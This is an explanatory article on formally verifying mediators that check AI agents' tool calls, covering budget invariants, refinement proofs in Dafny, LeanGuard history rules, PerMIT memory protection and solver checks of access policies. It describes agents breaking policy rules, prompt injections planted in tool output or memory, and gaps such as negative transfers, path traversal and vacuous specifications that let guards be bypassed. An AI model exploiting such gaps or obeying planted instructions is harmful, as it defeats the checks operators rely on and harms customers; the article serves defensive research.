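The induction for C + H ≤ 100 works for any number a, including negative ones, so a negative payment can pass the mediator's test just as the negative refund passed the shop's. Suppose the agent proposes a payment of −50. The mediator approves it because 0 + 0 − 50 ≤ 100, and H becomes −50. The payment service ignores negative payments, so it never confirms this one. The agent then proposes 150, and the mediator approves because −50 + 150 = 100. When the service confirms the second payment, C is 150 and H is −50. The invariant still holds because their sum is 100, even though 150 has left the account.

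The mistake is inferring C ≤ 100 from C + H ≤ 100, which is valid only if H is never negative. A careful specification would state C ≤ 100 as the goal and require a proof that it follows from the invariant. That proof needs H ≥ 0, which the proposal −50 violates. A type of positive amounts again fixes this, because H is then a sum of positive numbers.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports a real fault of this kind in the Concordat Python library, which controls which tools an agent may use at each point of a task. When an agent hands part of its budget to another agent, the library subtracts that amount from the first agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over −50 increased its own budget by 50. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. Nobody had claimed a proof for Concordat's budgets, but a proof of the wrong inequality would not have found the fault.

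Requiring positive amounts doesn't help if the service takes more than the mediator asked for. Suppose it adds a fee and takes 63 for a payment of 60, while another 40 is reserved. If the 40 also goes through, 103 leaves the account. Every theorem about the mediator is still true, but in the model a confirmation moves exactly the reserved amount, and here it moved more. If the mediator records the 63, then C + H is 103, the invariant has failed, and the induction no longer guarantees anything. The guard will still refuse further payments.

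The company could change the model so that the service may charge up to 5% extra. The mediator would then reserve 63 for a payment of 60 and refuse the payment of 40, because only 37 would be left. The proof would now depend on no fee exceeding 5%, which only the service's contract or a limit set at the bank can ensure.

Khan met this problem with language models that reason at length before they answer. Providers also charge for the hidden reasoning, but the usual cap on answer length does not limit it. Khan therefore excludes these models from the guarantee and recommends the provider's own controls as the main limit for them. For other models, the default method reserves four to six times the actual cost on average, which protects the spending cap but ties up a lot of money.

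### Refusing everything is also safe

A mediator that refuses every proposal satisfies all three obligations. To show that a mediator is useful, people must also prove that it admits legitimate requests. In the payment example, the theorem would be that the mediator approves the payment for every state that satisfies the invariant and every a > 0 with C + H + a ≤ 100. The proof looks trivial here because the condition is the guard itself, but it is harder for a complete program that looks up records and keeps a journal, where a bug might block every payment after a restart.

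No guard for this budget can be more permissive without breaking C + H ≤ 100. This guard can still refuse a payment that would have been harmless. For example, if the pending payment of 60 eventually fails, the refused payment of 50 would have fit within the budget.

The equivalence proof of Sankar and colleagues includes a theorem of this type, since it also shows that LeanGuard doesn't refuse a call that the policy permits. But the policy may permit too little. In one experiment, they let agents read data but not change anything, and ran them on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them require changes.

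A weaker condition is that the agent always has a way to finish. In Sikaroudi's library, the developer divides a task into states, such as "verified" or "awaiting approval", and declares which actions are possible in each. When the developer defines the agent, the library checks that every state can lead to a final one. A refund process would fail this check if a rejected request had no way to end. The check guarantees that a permitted way to finish exists, but the model may not take it.

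Liveness is the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the agent finishing. Sterling proves only safety and leaves liveness to separate work. The payment example shows why liveness is harder for a mediator to guarantee. If the service never reports the outcome of a payment of 60, the mediator holds that money forever and the agent has 40 left. The money can be released safely only if the service answers or a person checks the bank statement, and the mediator can't make either happen.

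### Refinement: from two numbers to a program

The proof for the payment mediator is about two numbers, C and H. A real program keeps a journal with an identifier, an amount and a status for every payment, and it has to survive restarts. Every detail of that program would complicate a direct proof of the invariant. Refinement splits the proof into two steps. The first is to prove the invariant for a simple model, and the second is to prove that every step of the detailed program matches a step that the simple model permits.

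Let the simple model have a single number T, the total that the mediator has committed. The only step that changes it is an approved payment, which raises T by a if T + a ≤ 100. To compare the program with this model, translate each journal into a value of T by adding up the amounts of all its entries. Suppose the journal contains a payment of 60:

- The program approves 40 and adds an entry. T rises from 60 to 100, which the model permits.
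- The service confirms the 60, and the program changes the status of the entry. T stays the same, which matches a step of the model in which nothing happens.
- The program restarts and loses its pending entries. T falls from 100 to 60, and the model has no such step.

The refinement proof fails at the restart, so it finds a bug that the proof about T alone could not have found.

Sikaroudi applies a finite version of this idea to specialised agents that developers derive from existing ones. Once the steps that only the new agent has are removed from its possible runs, the original agent must permit every run that remains. In one example, the original refund agent has to verify the customer's identity, propose the refund and obtain a person's approval. A derived agent adds `instant_refund`, which leads directly to the state "refunded", so the library rejects it. A program can search all the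 cases when there are finitely many states, but a payment mediator needs a proof because a journal can grow without limit.

Refinement preserves safety but not usefulness, because the detailed program may do less than the model permits. Sikaroudi's check also does not require the derived agent to offer every choice of the original. The detailed program therefore needs its own proof that it admits legitimate requests.

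### Havoc: a model that may return anything

*Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, applies refinement to an agentic framework, the software that calls a language model and carries out the actions it chooses. Moon and Varshney wrote the proofs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write conditions next to the code and a verifier tries to prove them with an SMT solver. Dafny, Lean, Rocq and B express the obligations differently, but the induction is the same.

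Moon and Varshney represent the language model as a Dafny method without a body. Only the method's return type, `Action`, restricts its answer, so Dafny must account for every value of that type whenever the program calls the method. Verification researchers call this "havoc". It expresses "for every proposal" in a program, and it covers a mistaken model, a hostile one and one that picks actions at random.

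Moon and Varshney call the resulting guarantee universal, in contrast to attack tests, which cover only the cases tried. It covers every value of the type `Action`, so, as they point out, including a general shell command in that type weakens it. If the payment mediator's type contained all integers, havoc would include −50, and the verifier would still accept C + H ≤ 100.

The safety condition applies to a step. In each step, the language model chooses an action a, and the framework moves from state s to state s′ and emits an event e, such as reading a file. The condition Π(s, a, e, s′) can refer to all four. An invariant is the special case that depends only on the state. When the framework rejects an action, it emits an event with no effect, so the condition also constrains what happens after a refusal. The theorem requires a defined next step for every state and every action, however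 strange the action.

### The conditions R1 to R3 and the soundness theorem

There are two systems, a simple model M and a detailed system I. Each has its own safety condition, Π_M and Π_I. Write m ~ i if state m of the model corresponds to state i of the detailed system, and use the same sign for corresponding events. In the payment example, m would be the number T, and i would be a journal whose amounts add up to T. The detailed system refines the model if it meets three conditions:

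- R1: The initial states correspond.
- R2: Suppose m ~ i, and the detailed system goes from i to i′ on action a and emits event e. Then the model can go from m to some state m′ on the same action and emit an event d, with m′ ~ i′ and d ~ e.
- R3: For every such pair of steps, if the model's step is safe, so is the detailed one: Π_M(m, a, d, m′) implies Π_I(i, a, e, i′).

The soundness theorem adds one assumption, that every step of the simple model satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions. Dafny has to prove this too. The conclusion is that every step of the detailed system satisfies Π_I, whatever chooses the actions.

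The proof takes an arbitrary run of the detailed system and builds a matching run of the simple model. R1 provides the starting point, and R2 provides one model step for each detailed step, with the same action. The simple model is safe for every sequence of actions, so this run of it is safe. R3 then implies that each step of the detailed run is safe too. The proof does not depend on how the AI chose its actions or how capable it is.

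As with any refinement, the theorem limits what the framework may do but doesn't require it to do anything. If the simple model permits a step that has no effect for every action, a framework that rejects everything satisfies R1 to R3.

The theorem also covers only modelled events. To extend it to the real world, Moon and Varshney must assume complete mediation, which they call "effect exclusivity". They name three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might be missing, an effect might bypass the modelled interface, or the condition Π_I might not express what people meant by safety. Dafny would report only the missing proof.

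### PocketFlow and the compiled Python

They chose PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A developer describes an agent's work as a graph of nodes connected by labelled edges. After each node runs, PocketFlow follows the edge whose label matches the action the node returned. The action interface in the proof has four variants. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace, may call only tools on a list, and may not exceed a maximum number of steps.

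To prove the three rules, Moon and Varshney needed a stronger invariant, as in the payment example. It also requires, among other things, that the length of the recorded history match the step counter. None of the rules refers to the history, but the refinement proof depends on it.

In the published theorem, the file rule permits any path that starts with the name of the workspace folder. If this is a plain text comparison and nothing simplifies the path beforehand, the theorem would still be true if the system opened `/work/../secrets`, which starts with `/work` but leads out of the folder.

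Dafny then compiles the verified program to Python. The method without a body becomes a call to a small piece of connecting code, which fetches the next action from whatever the operator has plugged in, normally a language model with a parser for its output. The trusted computing base includes the parser, the connecting code, Dafny's verifier and compiler, the policy, and the definitions of which states and events correspond. Moon and Varshney also tested the compilation, without proving it correct, by running the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions. It recorded only permitted events.

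The guarantee therefore applies to a Dafny program modelled on PocketFlow and, if the compiler is correct, to the Python generated from it. It doesn't cover simultaneous operations or timing. Covering two payments approved at the same moment, for example, would require a richer model.

Moon and Varshney write in their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, that their work is, to their knowledge, ["the first deductive formal verification of an agentic framework"]. Whether it is the first depends partly on what counts as a framework. A month after their preprint, *Lean4Agent* (2026) claimed, also "to the best of our knowledge", to be the first to model, verify and refine agent systems uniformly in a language like Lean.

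### Four runs and a condition that was always true

Language models wrote most of the specification and the proofs. Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the Dafny files. If Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline could repair the proof file and try again.

If a language model reads a program before writing its specification, the specification may just describe what the program does, and the program would then satisfy it automatically. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety condition receives only a description of the interface and a prewritten template, not the code. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier and compared the pipeline with and without it.

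Before the final verification, each specification had to pass three tests:

- The Dafny files must parse and have correct types, within 30 seconds.
- The proof must fail when the pipeline reduces the invariant to its most basic clause and empties the supporting proofs. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- The proof must fail when a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file.

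They ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed the three tests, and Dafny proved every final obligation. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, not including the work of finding the proofs. That work used most of the tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and the runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more than those with it. The runs covered only two small workflows and one very small framework, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

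The document workflow produced the most instructive result. Its agent may read only documents on an approved list, and it records each one it reads in a list called `docs_read`. The template had fields for tool calls and permitted tools but none for documents.

With the barrier, the language model could not see the code, so it used the template's fields as substitutes. It recorded each document as a tool call and required it to be on the list of permitted tools. This safety condition used the wrong names but correctly restricted the documents. Without the barrier, the model could see that the workflow had no tool calls of this kind, and it left that field empty in every step. The safety condition still required every recorded tool call to be on the permitted list, but with no calls recorded it was true in every state, and no condition covered the documents.

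A property is vacuous if it holds only because nothing in the model can ever exercise it. This property was vacuous, yet it passed all three tests and Dafny verified it. The tests had damaged the invariant and the refinement proof, which did matter, so the damaged versions failed as they should. No test checked whether each safety condition ever had anything to restrict. Moon and Varshney conclude that their tests are necessary but not sufficient, and propose also checking that the field behind each condition can become non-empty. They had not yet added this check to the pipeline.

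The payment mediator could go wrong in the same way. If its model never updated C and H, both would remain 0, C + H ≤ 100 would always hold, and the agent could spend any total through payments of up to 100 each. Requiring a proof that every approved payment raises C + H by exactly its amount would expose the mistake. More general methods introduce faults into a program and check whether it still verifies against its specification. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, did this for Dafny programs and found five weak specifications among the cases they examined by hand.

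## Rules that depend on earlier actions and on where data came from

The payment mediator can summarise earlier actions in two numbers, but many rules require a more detailed record. Suppose the shop adds three rules for refunds. The agent may refund each order only once, it must read the order first, and it needs a customer confirmation that hasn't already been used for another refund. A call to refund $450 on order 12346 looks the same whether it follows these rules or breaks all of them, so the mediator has to check its journal of earlier events.

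Agents do break such rules. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a language for rules about sequences of tool calls, cites a common finding that agents succeed at single calls but fail when they have to combine them. Sankar and colleagues found 33 forbidden calls in their tests without a mediator, and 17 of these broke a rule about what had to happen first.

### Previous, once and since

Past-time operators turn a statement about a single event into a statement about the history. LeanGuard has three:

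- `previous p` is true if p held at the preceding event.
- `once p` is true if p held at some earlier event.
- `p since q` is true if q held at some earlier event and p has held at every event after it.

Suppose the journal contains four events when the agent proposes to refund $450 on order 12346:

1. The customer logs in.
2. The agent reads order 12346.
3. The customer confirms a refund of $450 on order 12346.
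4. The agent reads another of her orders.

"The agent has read order 12346 at least once" is true because of event 2. "The agent has not once refunded order 12346" is also true, and a policy can use this form to allow only one refund per order. "The order has stayed unchanged since the customer confirmed" is true because of event 3. If an employee had edited the order after that, the statement would be false and the customer would have to confirm again.

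With the operator `previous`, the statement "The previous event was a confirmation" is false here only because the agent has looked at a different order since the confirmation. LeanGuard therefore lets a policy's author restrict an operator to events that concern the same order, customer or conversation. The latest event on order 12346 is the confirmation, so the restricted statement is true. The author can also set a time window, for example so that a confirmation counts for only ten minutes.

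A monitor can evaluate such statements without rereading the whole journal. After each new event, `once p` is true if p holds for that event or if `once p` was already true. Similarly, `p since q` is true if q holds for the new event, or if p holds for it and `p since q` was already true. If the statements have no time windows, the monitor only needs to store one bit per operator per order.

Definitions vary slightly between systems. In *MENTOR* (2026), `once` also covers the current event. This doesn't affect a rule that requires a check before a booking, because the two are separate calls.

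*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general form of an approval rule: for every object o, an irreversible action on o requires an earlier approval for o. If the approval did not have to be for the same object, a customer's approval for a $10 refund on one order would also permit a refund on any other.

The operators can't count or calculate. As the survey *SoK* (2026) explains, they yield only true or false, so a limit on an error rate over the last hour needs a richer logic or a special encoding. LeanGuard avoids the problem by letting ordinary Lean programs compute the basic conditions. These programs can read the whole history and add up amounts.

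### How LeanGuard reaches a decision

A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. A permit places a call in an authorized class, such as "customer-service agents may issue refunds". A requirement states something that must also be true, such as the customer's confirmation. A prohibition rules an action out whatever else is true, for example switching off security controls or erasing an audit log. Counting only the rules that apply to the call in question, the mediator approves exactly when

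(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition holds) and (no evaluation failed).

A call without a permit therefore fails by default, and a broad permit can't override a missing confirmation.

Because of the last condition, a missing fraud flag blocks a refund. LeanGuard treats "false" and "could not be evaluated" as different results. The condition also blocks some legitimate calls. In the customer-service tests described below, 72 calls failed because the connecting software mishandled the precision of prices.

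The program that computes these decisions could itself contain mistakes. It might accept `p since q` when q never happened, for example. To exclude this, Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of a policy a second time, independently of the program, using a Lean library for temporal logic. The operators of that library look forward in time, so the researchers reversed the journal and put the newest event first. Moving forward through the reversed journal means going back in time, and each past-time operator becomes a familiar forward one:

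| LeanGuard | Reversed journal |
|---|---|
| `previous p` | p holds at the next position |
| `once p` | p holds eventually |
| `p since q` | p holds until q does |

The researchers proved that the program always agrees with this second definition, first for single formulas and then for the complete decision, including the error condition. Time windows and restrictions to one order have no counterpart in standard temporal logic, so the researchers extended the library's definitions to cover them.

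### Attempts, outcomes and single-use approvals

The result of a history rule also depends on what the journal records. After an approved call, LeanGuard adds to the call's journal entry whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. The rule that an agent may refund an order only once has to count attempts, because an earlier refund may still be under way, as in the payment example. The rule that the agent must have read the order has to count only successful reads, because a failed read gives the agent no information. *MENTOR* likewise specifies that a failed call does not by itself fulfil an obligation.

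Each entry also keeps the facts the mediator based its decision on. If a tool later reports a different price for the order, the old entry doesn't change, so new text can't change the history that future decisions use.

When an action requires the customer's consent, LeanGuard ties her confirmation to the action, its arguments, the order concerned, the order's current revision and the details on her screen. The confirmation counts only if all of these match and nobody has revoked or used it. If she confirms a $450 payment to her own card, the agent can't use that confirmation to send the money to a gift card or pay it twice.

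Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a product exchange in which a tool's output contains a planted instruction to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. An agent without the mediator follows the instruction. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card isn't on her account. The agent then asks her, and the corrected call goes through.

### Results on customer-service tasks

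The first LeanGuard experiment used 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a written company policy. Of these tasks, 114 were in retail, 50 were for an airline and 114 were in telecom. A language model drafted the Lean rules from the written policies, and people corrected them. Each of the five Qwen models attempted every task three times: without the mediator, with a mediator that reported only that it had not executed a call, and with one that also named the failed rule and gave a hint.

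| | No mediator | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed, all | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The real number may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether the customer had consented.

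With feedback, the share of tasks completed fell overall from 72.7% to 70.9%, a drop that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). With bare refusals, the drop is larger and probably real (p = 0.007). In retail, success fell 7.9 points even with feedback. In a repetition with one model and four random seeds, retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. Part of the reason may be a history rule in the Lean policy that lets an agent modify a retail order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 refusals. The researchers didn't test how much success would recover without it.

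They also compared LeanGuard with two other guards on the share of conversations in which a forbidden call took effect. The share was 2.0% with no guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to inspect calls, and 2.6% with Progent, which applies symbolic restrictions to them. Neither guard's result differs significantly from the result with no guard. But the comparison favours LeanGuard, because its own policy determined which calls counted as forbidden.

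Feedback helped agents recover from refusals, though not often. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated fewer hopeless requests. Agents later carried out 9.1% of refused actions correctly, up from 5.5% without feedback. To recover, an agent typically looked up the customer or obtained her confirmation, then proposed the call again.

The repair search is another way to recover, but it could help only with the 252 of 1,613 policy refusals that were caused by wrong arguments. The other refusals needed an earlier step, the customer's approval or a different tool, or could not be fixed because the policy prohibited the action. Of the 88 repairs that Lean proved, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

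Such a proof shows that the policy permits the edited call, but the customer may still want something else. Whoever sets up the search has to define which edits preserve the customer's intent. In 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many repairs were sensible, although the agents that found these repairs may have had easier tasks.

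### Results under attack with a read-only policy

The second experiment was the read-only test on DTap, whose attacks are instructions given to the agent directly or planted in material it reads. Sankar and colleagues ran 2,611 cases from seven of DTap's 14 domains, each with and without LeanGuard. Both runs of a case began from the same state, and the models always chose their most likely next word, which makes the runs easier to compare. Outside the medical domain, 82.8% of the pairs of runs matched exactly up to the first call that LeanGuard would stop.

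The agents could read only the customer's own records and public data, and nobody was available to confirm an action.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with | Direct attacks successful, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
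| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| File system | 22.2% → 3.0% | none tested |
| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

In travel and finance, LeanGuard stopped every direct attack but also every ordinary task, so the zero success rates for those attacks don't show that it can tell an attack from legitimate work. The researchers describe these rates as an upper bound on its protection.

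Telecom was the exception because most of its ordinary tasks could be completed just by reading records, so the same policy blocked nearly all direct attacks without measurably hindering those tasks. Where ordinary work requires changes, the result depends on how precisely the operator can permit them. The experiment did not test such permissions.

Agents solved 1,918 ordinary cases without the mediator but failed them with it. In 810 of these, the mediator first refused a change for which nobody had issued permission. Another 992 were medical cases that failed because the mediator refused to register the patient. Excluding the medical domain, the mediator reduced success on ordinary tasks from 60.2% to 24.3% and the success of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%. The figures omit 10% to 14% of runs in each version, mainly because a conversation grew too long or the benchmark's automatic judge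 failed.

Attacks still succeeded in 289 runs, counting direct and indirect attacks. LeanGuard approved no call that changed anything in any of these runs, and in 158 it approved no call at all. The harm came from the agent's reply to the user, which a check on tool calls does not cover. Some agents misstated a bill or asked for passport details on a false pretext, and some medical agents gave manipulated diagnoses or ignored allergies. In customer service and travel, attacks that needed only a harmful reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time, down from 41.0%.

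### Labels that follow the data

A rule can also concern the data an agent uses. The shop may want to keep its fraud notes from customers (confidentiality) and prevent web page text from determining which account receives a refund (integrity). Information-flow control labels each piece of data and carries the label over to anything derived from it, as Tether does with files.

Labels catch copying, but a language model can also pass on information without copying anything. Suppose an agent reads each order's fraud flag, then tells customers with flagged orders "We are looking into your request" and all others "Your refund is on its way". Neither sentence mentions fraud, and both are acceptable answers. But a customer who knows the pattern can tell from the answer whether the shop suspects her.

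### What a monitor can't see in a single run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) showed that a mechanism that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Whether a run breaks such a policy must depend on that run alone, and the violation must occur at a definite step that nothing later can undo.

According to the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a monitor can enforce "no message after reading file F" but not "the value of x is not correlated with the value of y". A monitor can enforce rules made from `previous`, `once` and `since` because the history up to a call determines whether the call is allowed. Basin (2012) describes later models in which a monitor can also suppress or insert actions. These models are closer to a mediator, which refuses one call and lets the agent continue.

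Three simple agents show why correlation is different:

| Agent | Answer if the order is not flagged | Answer if the order is flagged | Reveals the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | "We are looking into it" | "We are looking into it" | No |
| Cheerful | "Your refund is on its way" | "Your refund is on its way" | No |
| Leaky | "Your refund is on its way" | "We are looking into it" | Yes |

The leaky agent's run is identical to a run of the cheerful agent on an unflagged order, and to a run of the cautious agent on a flagged one. The leak is therefore visible only in a comparison of the two runs, and a monitor that judges runs one at a time and accepts both harmless agents must accept everything the leaky agent does.

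Noninterference requires that if two runs have the same inputs except for the secret, everything an outsider can observe is the same in both. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements on sets of runs and showed that secure information flow is one of them. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics that researchers have since developed to express such requirements.

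A monitor can still prevent the leak with a stricter rule about single runs. For example, after the agent has read a fraud note, the monitor could allow it to send customers only one fixed sentence. This rule would also block many harmless answers. Another option is to design the system so that the agent never sees the sensitive data, and then prove noninterference for the whole design. The proof compares runs, so the running mediator only has to apply ordinary rules.

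### PerMIT: noninterference for an agent's memory

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps between conversations. An attacker can plant text on a web page, which the agent stores and which influences an unrelated task weeks later. PerMIT classifies as trusted only what the user typed and the values the user has confirmed. All other content from outside, including every tool result, is untrusted.

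Suppose the agent saved a supplier's account number from a web page last week, and the user now asks it to pay the supplier:

1. The agent asks its memory for the account number. A second language model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted notes. The agent receives only a handle, a reference such as "item 3", and can't read the text behind it.
2. The agent proposes a payment with item 3 as the recipient.
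3. A confirmation gate displays the exact account number, its source, the payment tool and the user's original instruction.
4. If the user accepts, the payment tool receives exactly that number, and the memory stores a trusted copy of it for use with that tool. If she declines, the payment doesn't happen.

An automated verifier can take the user's place at the gate.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design in Lean. The first, Action Integrity, states that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or an exact value the user confirmed for that tool. This is a property of single runs, and they prove it by induction over the run's steps.

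An approval in PerMIT permits more than an approval in LeanGuard does, because the agent can reuse it. It covers one value and one tool, but doesn't restrict when the agent uses the value or what the other arguments are. If the user has confirmed one supplier's account number and, separately, an amount of $5,000 meant for another supplier, the theorem allows a payment of $5,000 to the first supplier. Once the user has confirmed a value for any purpose, the agent can also pass it to tools that only fetch data, such as a web search, unless the operator adds a stricter check.

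The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They begin with the same trusted memory, the user types the same things, and the agent makes the same random choices. The untrusted notes can differ in any way. Let D be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and let B be the agent's behaviour, including its tool calls. The theorem states:

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

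Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through the gate. Full noninterference would forbid even that influence, so the agent could never use anything it learned from the web. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the displayed text is harmless. If the user accepts an attacker's plausible-looking account number, the money is lost even though both theorems still hold.

The proof compares the two runs step by step. As long as the agent has seen the same things in both, it chooses the same next operation. If that operation displays nothing, the reply is a fixed acknowledgement, a handle or a trusted value, and it is the same in both runs. If the operation displays something, the text and the decision are the same in both runs because the records are equal, so the agent receives the same reply.

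This argument fails if even a small detail of a reply depends on untrusted text. Chinaei (2026) explains in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can reveal information. In PerMIT, a failed search, an empty result and a missing entry therefore all produce the same reply. Work on the Lean proof also exposed a subtler leak in the specification. Originally, confirming an untrusted note changed its label but not its identifying number. That number depended on how many notes an attacker had planted, so the agent could have learned something about the hidden memory. The corrected design creates a new copy of the note and numbers trusted notes separately.

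Both theorems assume that labels give the true source of each note, that stored notes don't change and that the gate displays values accurately. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends to use it with that tool, and an automated verifier can get this wrong. The guarantees don't cover timing, so an agent could still learn something from how long a search takes. The Lean proofs cover a single user's memory, while a system for sharing notes between users has only pen-and-paper proofs. Nobody has proved that the running software matches the Lean model.

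Jiang and colleagues tested the design with four language models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory until a later conversation. With an ordinary searchable memory and no defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With PerMIT and a gate that accepted everything, 0% or 10% succeeded, so most of the improvement did not depend on good decisions at the gate. When the agent's own model or a small Qwen model decided what the gate accepted, no attack succeeded.

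When the agent's own model made the decisions, the main usefulness score was also 1 to 7 points lower than with a simulated user who always decided correctly. The attacks were not designed to deceive these verifiers, and the researchers list the search for attacks designed to do so as an open question.

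## Proving the mediator, the policy or each single action

The proofs described so far establish different things. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard evaluates every policy correctly. The induction for the payment mediator showed that one particular guard protects one budget. Other designs prove only that the next action is allowed, just before it runs.

Proving the mediator, the policy or each single action is called formal verification in every case, and a more specific term can still be ambiguous. NVIDIA lists "formal policy verification" as a feature of OpenShell, its runtime for agents, where a solver searches the policy itself for dangerous gaps. Oracle's *From AI Assistance to Governed AI Action* uses the same phrase for checking an agent's plan against a policy, which doesn't prove that the model or the whole system is correct.

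### Three theorems about a refund

Suppose the shop now allows refunds above $500, but only with a manager's approval. Somebody translates this rule into a policy, and the mediator's program applies the policy to each proposal. Write Permits(Q, p) if policy Q permits proposal p, Approves(Q, p) if the program approves p when it runs with Q, and Rule(p) if p respects the shop's rule. For simplicity, p also includes the trusted facts needed for the decision. Three different theorems are then possible:

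- About the mediator: for every policy Q and every proposal p, Approves(Q, p) holds exactly when Permits(Q, p) does.
- About the policy: for one given policy Q and every proposal p, Permits(Q, p) implies Rule(p).
- About the action: for one given policy Q and one given proposal p, Permits(Q, p) holds.

A proof about the mediator rules out mistakes in its program, even for policies nobody has written yet. A proof about the policy rules out gaps in Q that would let a forbidden refund through. A proof about an action shows only that this action doesn't break Q, so the next action needs a new proof.

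Each theorem can be true while another is false. For example, suppose policy A permits a refund if it is at most $500 or a manager has approved it. Policy B permits the same refunds, plus any refund to a gold member, because someone forgot to remove an old promotion. A faulty version of the program treats a missing approval record as an approval.

| Situation | Program correct? | Policy respects the rule? | Policy permits this refund? | Result |
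|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, policy B, $750 to a gold member without approval | Yes | No | Yes | Paid, against the shop's rule |
| Faulty program, policy A, $750 without an approval record | No | Yes | No | Paid, against the shop's rule |
| Faulty program, policy B, $40 | No | No | Yes | Paid, and harmless |

A correct program and a correct policy together guarantee that every approved refund respects the shop's rule. A proof for each executed action can replace the proof about the program, because both show that the policy permits whatever runs. It can't replace the proof about the policy, because the gold member's $750 refund has a valid proof that policy B permits it, even though the refund breaks the shop's rule.

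The approval obligation in the payment example is also a theorem about a policy. Its rule compares the state before and after a payment, so it can limit a total, which the shop's rule can't do because it concerns single refunds.

### How a solver searches every request

To find out whether policy B respects the shop's rule, a solver looks for a refund that the policy permits and the rule forbids:

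(amount ≤ 500 or approved or gold) and amount > 500 and not approved.

The bracketed part of the formula is policy B, and the rest describes a refund that breaks the rule. All three values are unknowns, so the formula covers every possible refund.

An SMT solver treats each condition as true or false and looks for a combination that makes the whole formula true. A separate arithmetic procedure checks whether any numbers fit that combination. Here "amount > 500" has to be true and "approved" has to be false. That makes "amount ≤ 500" false, since no number is both above 500 and at most 500. So "gold" has to be true for the bracket to be true, and the solver returns an example such as a $501 refund to a gold member without approval.

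If the shop deletes the exception for gold members, nothing can make the bracket true, and the solver reports that no counterexample exists.

### Google's checks for CEL

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents an analysis of this type for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions on requests. An AI agent that writes policies may produce one that passes every existing test and still fails on other requests, so Google wants proofs in addition to tests. The framework uses Z3 and offers three checks:

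- Equivalence asks whether two expressions always give the same result. In Google's example, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. An agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere, and the verifier reports a request from outside production as the counterexample.
- Validity asks whether an expression is true for every input. Somebody assumes that every port is either above 1024 or at most 80, and the verifier returns port 81.
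- Assumptions and assertions express a rule about a whole policy. Whenever the assumptions hold, the assertions must hold too.

The example for assertions resembles the shop's problem. A policy decides which programs may start on a company's computers, and the rule is that only an administrator may start one without approval. The policy contains this rule, but an earlier line already admits every privileged program in production. The verifier finds a privileged production program that the policy lets a non-administrator start without approval. Google calls such an assertion an "invariant", although it concerns each request separately.

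A solver can only find violations of rules that somebody has written down. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* gives a condition that admits requests to a finance server if their path starts with `/v1/statements`. It would also admit `/v1/statements-internal`. Z3 could find this path easily, but only if someone has it check whether the condition admits any path outside the intended folder.

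The verifier can also return "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a custom function whose behaviour is unknown to it. A team that deploys a policy after this result has no proof that the policy is correct. Google guarantees that every reported violation is real, so developers don't waste time on false alarms. For safety, it matters more that a tool doesn't report a policy as correct when it has a gap. The framework also limits how deeply it searches nested data, such as lists of lists, and finding no counterexample within a search limit doesn't rule out one beyond it.

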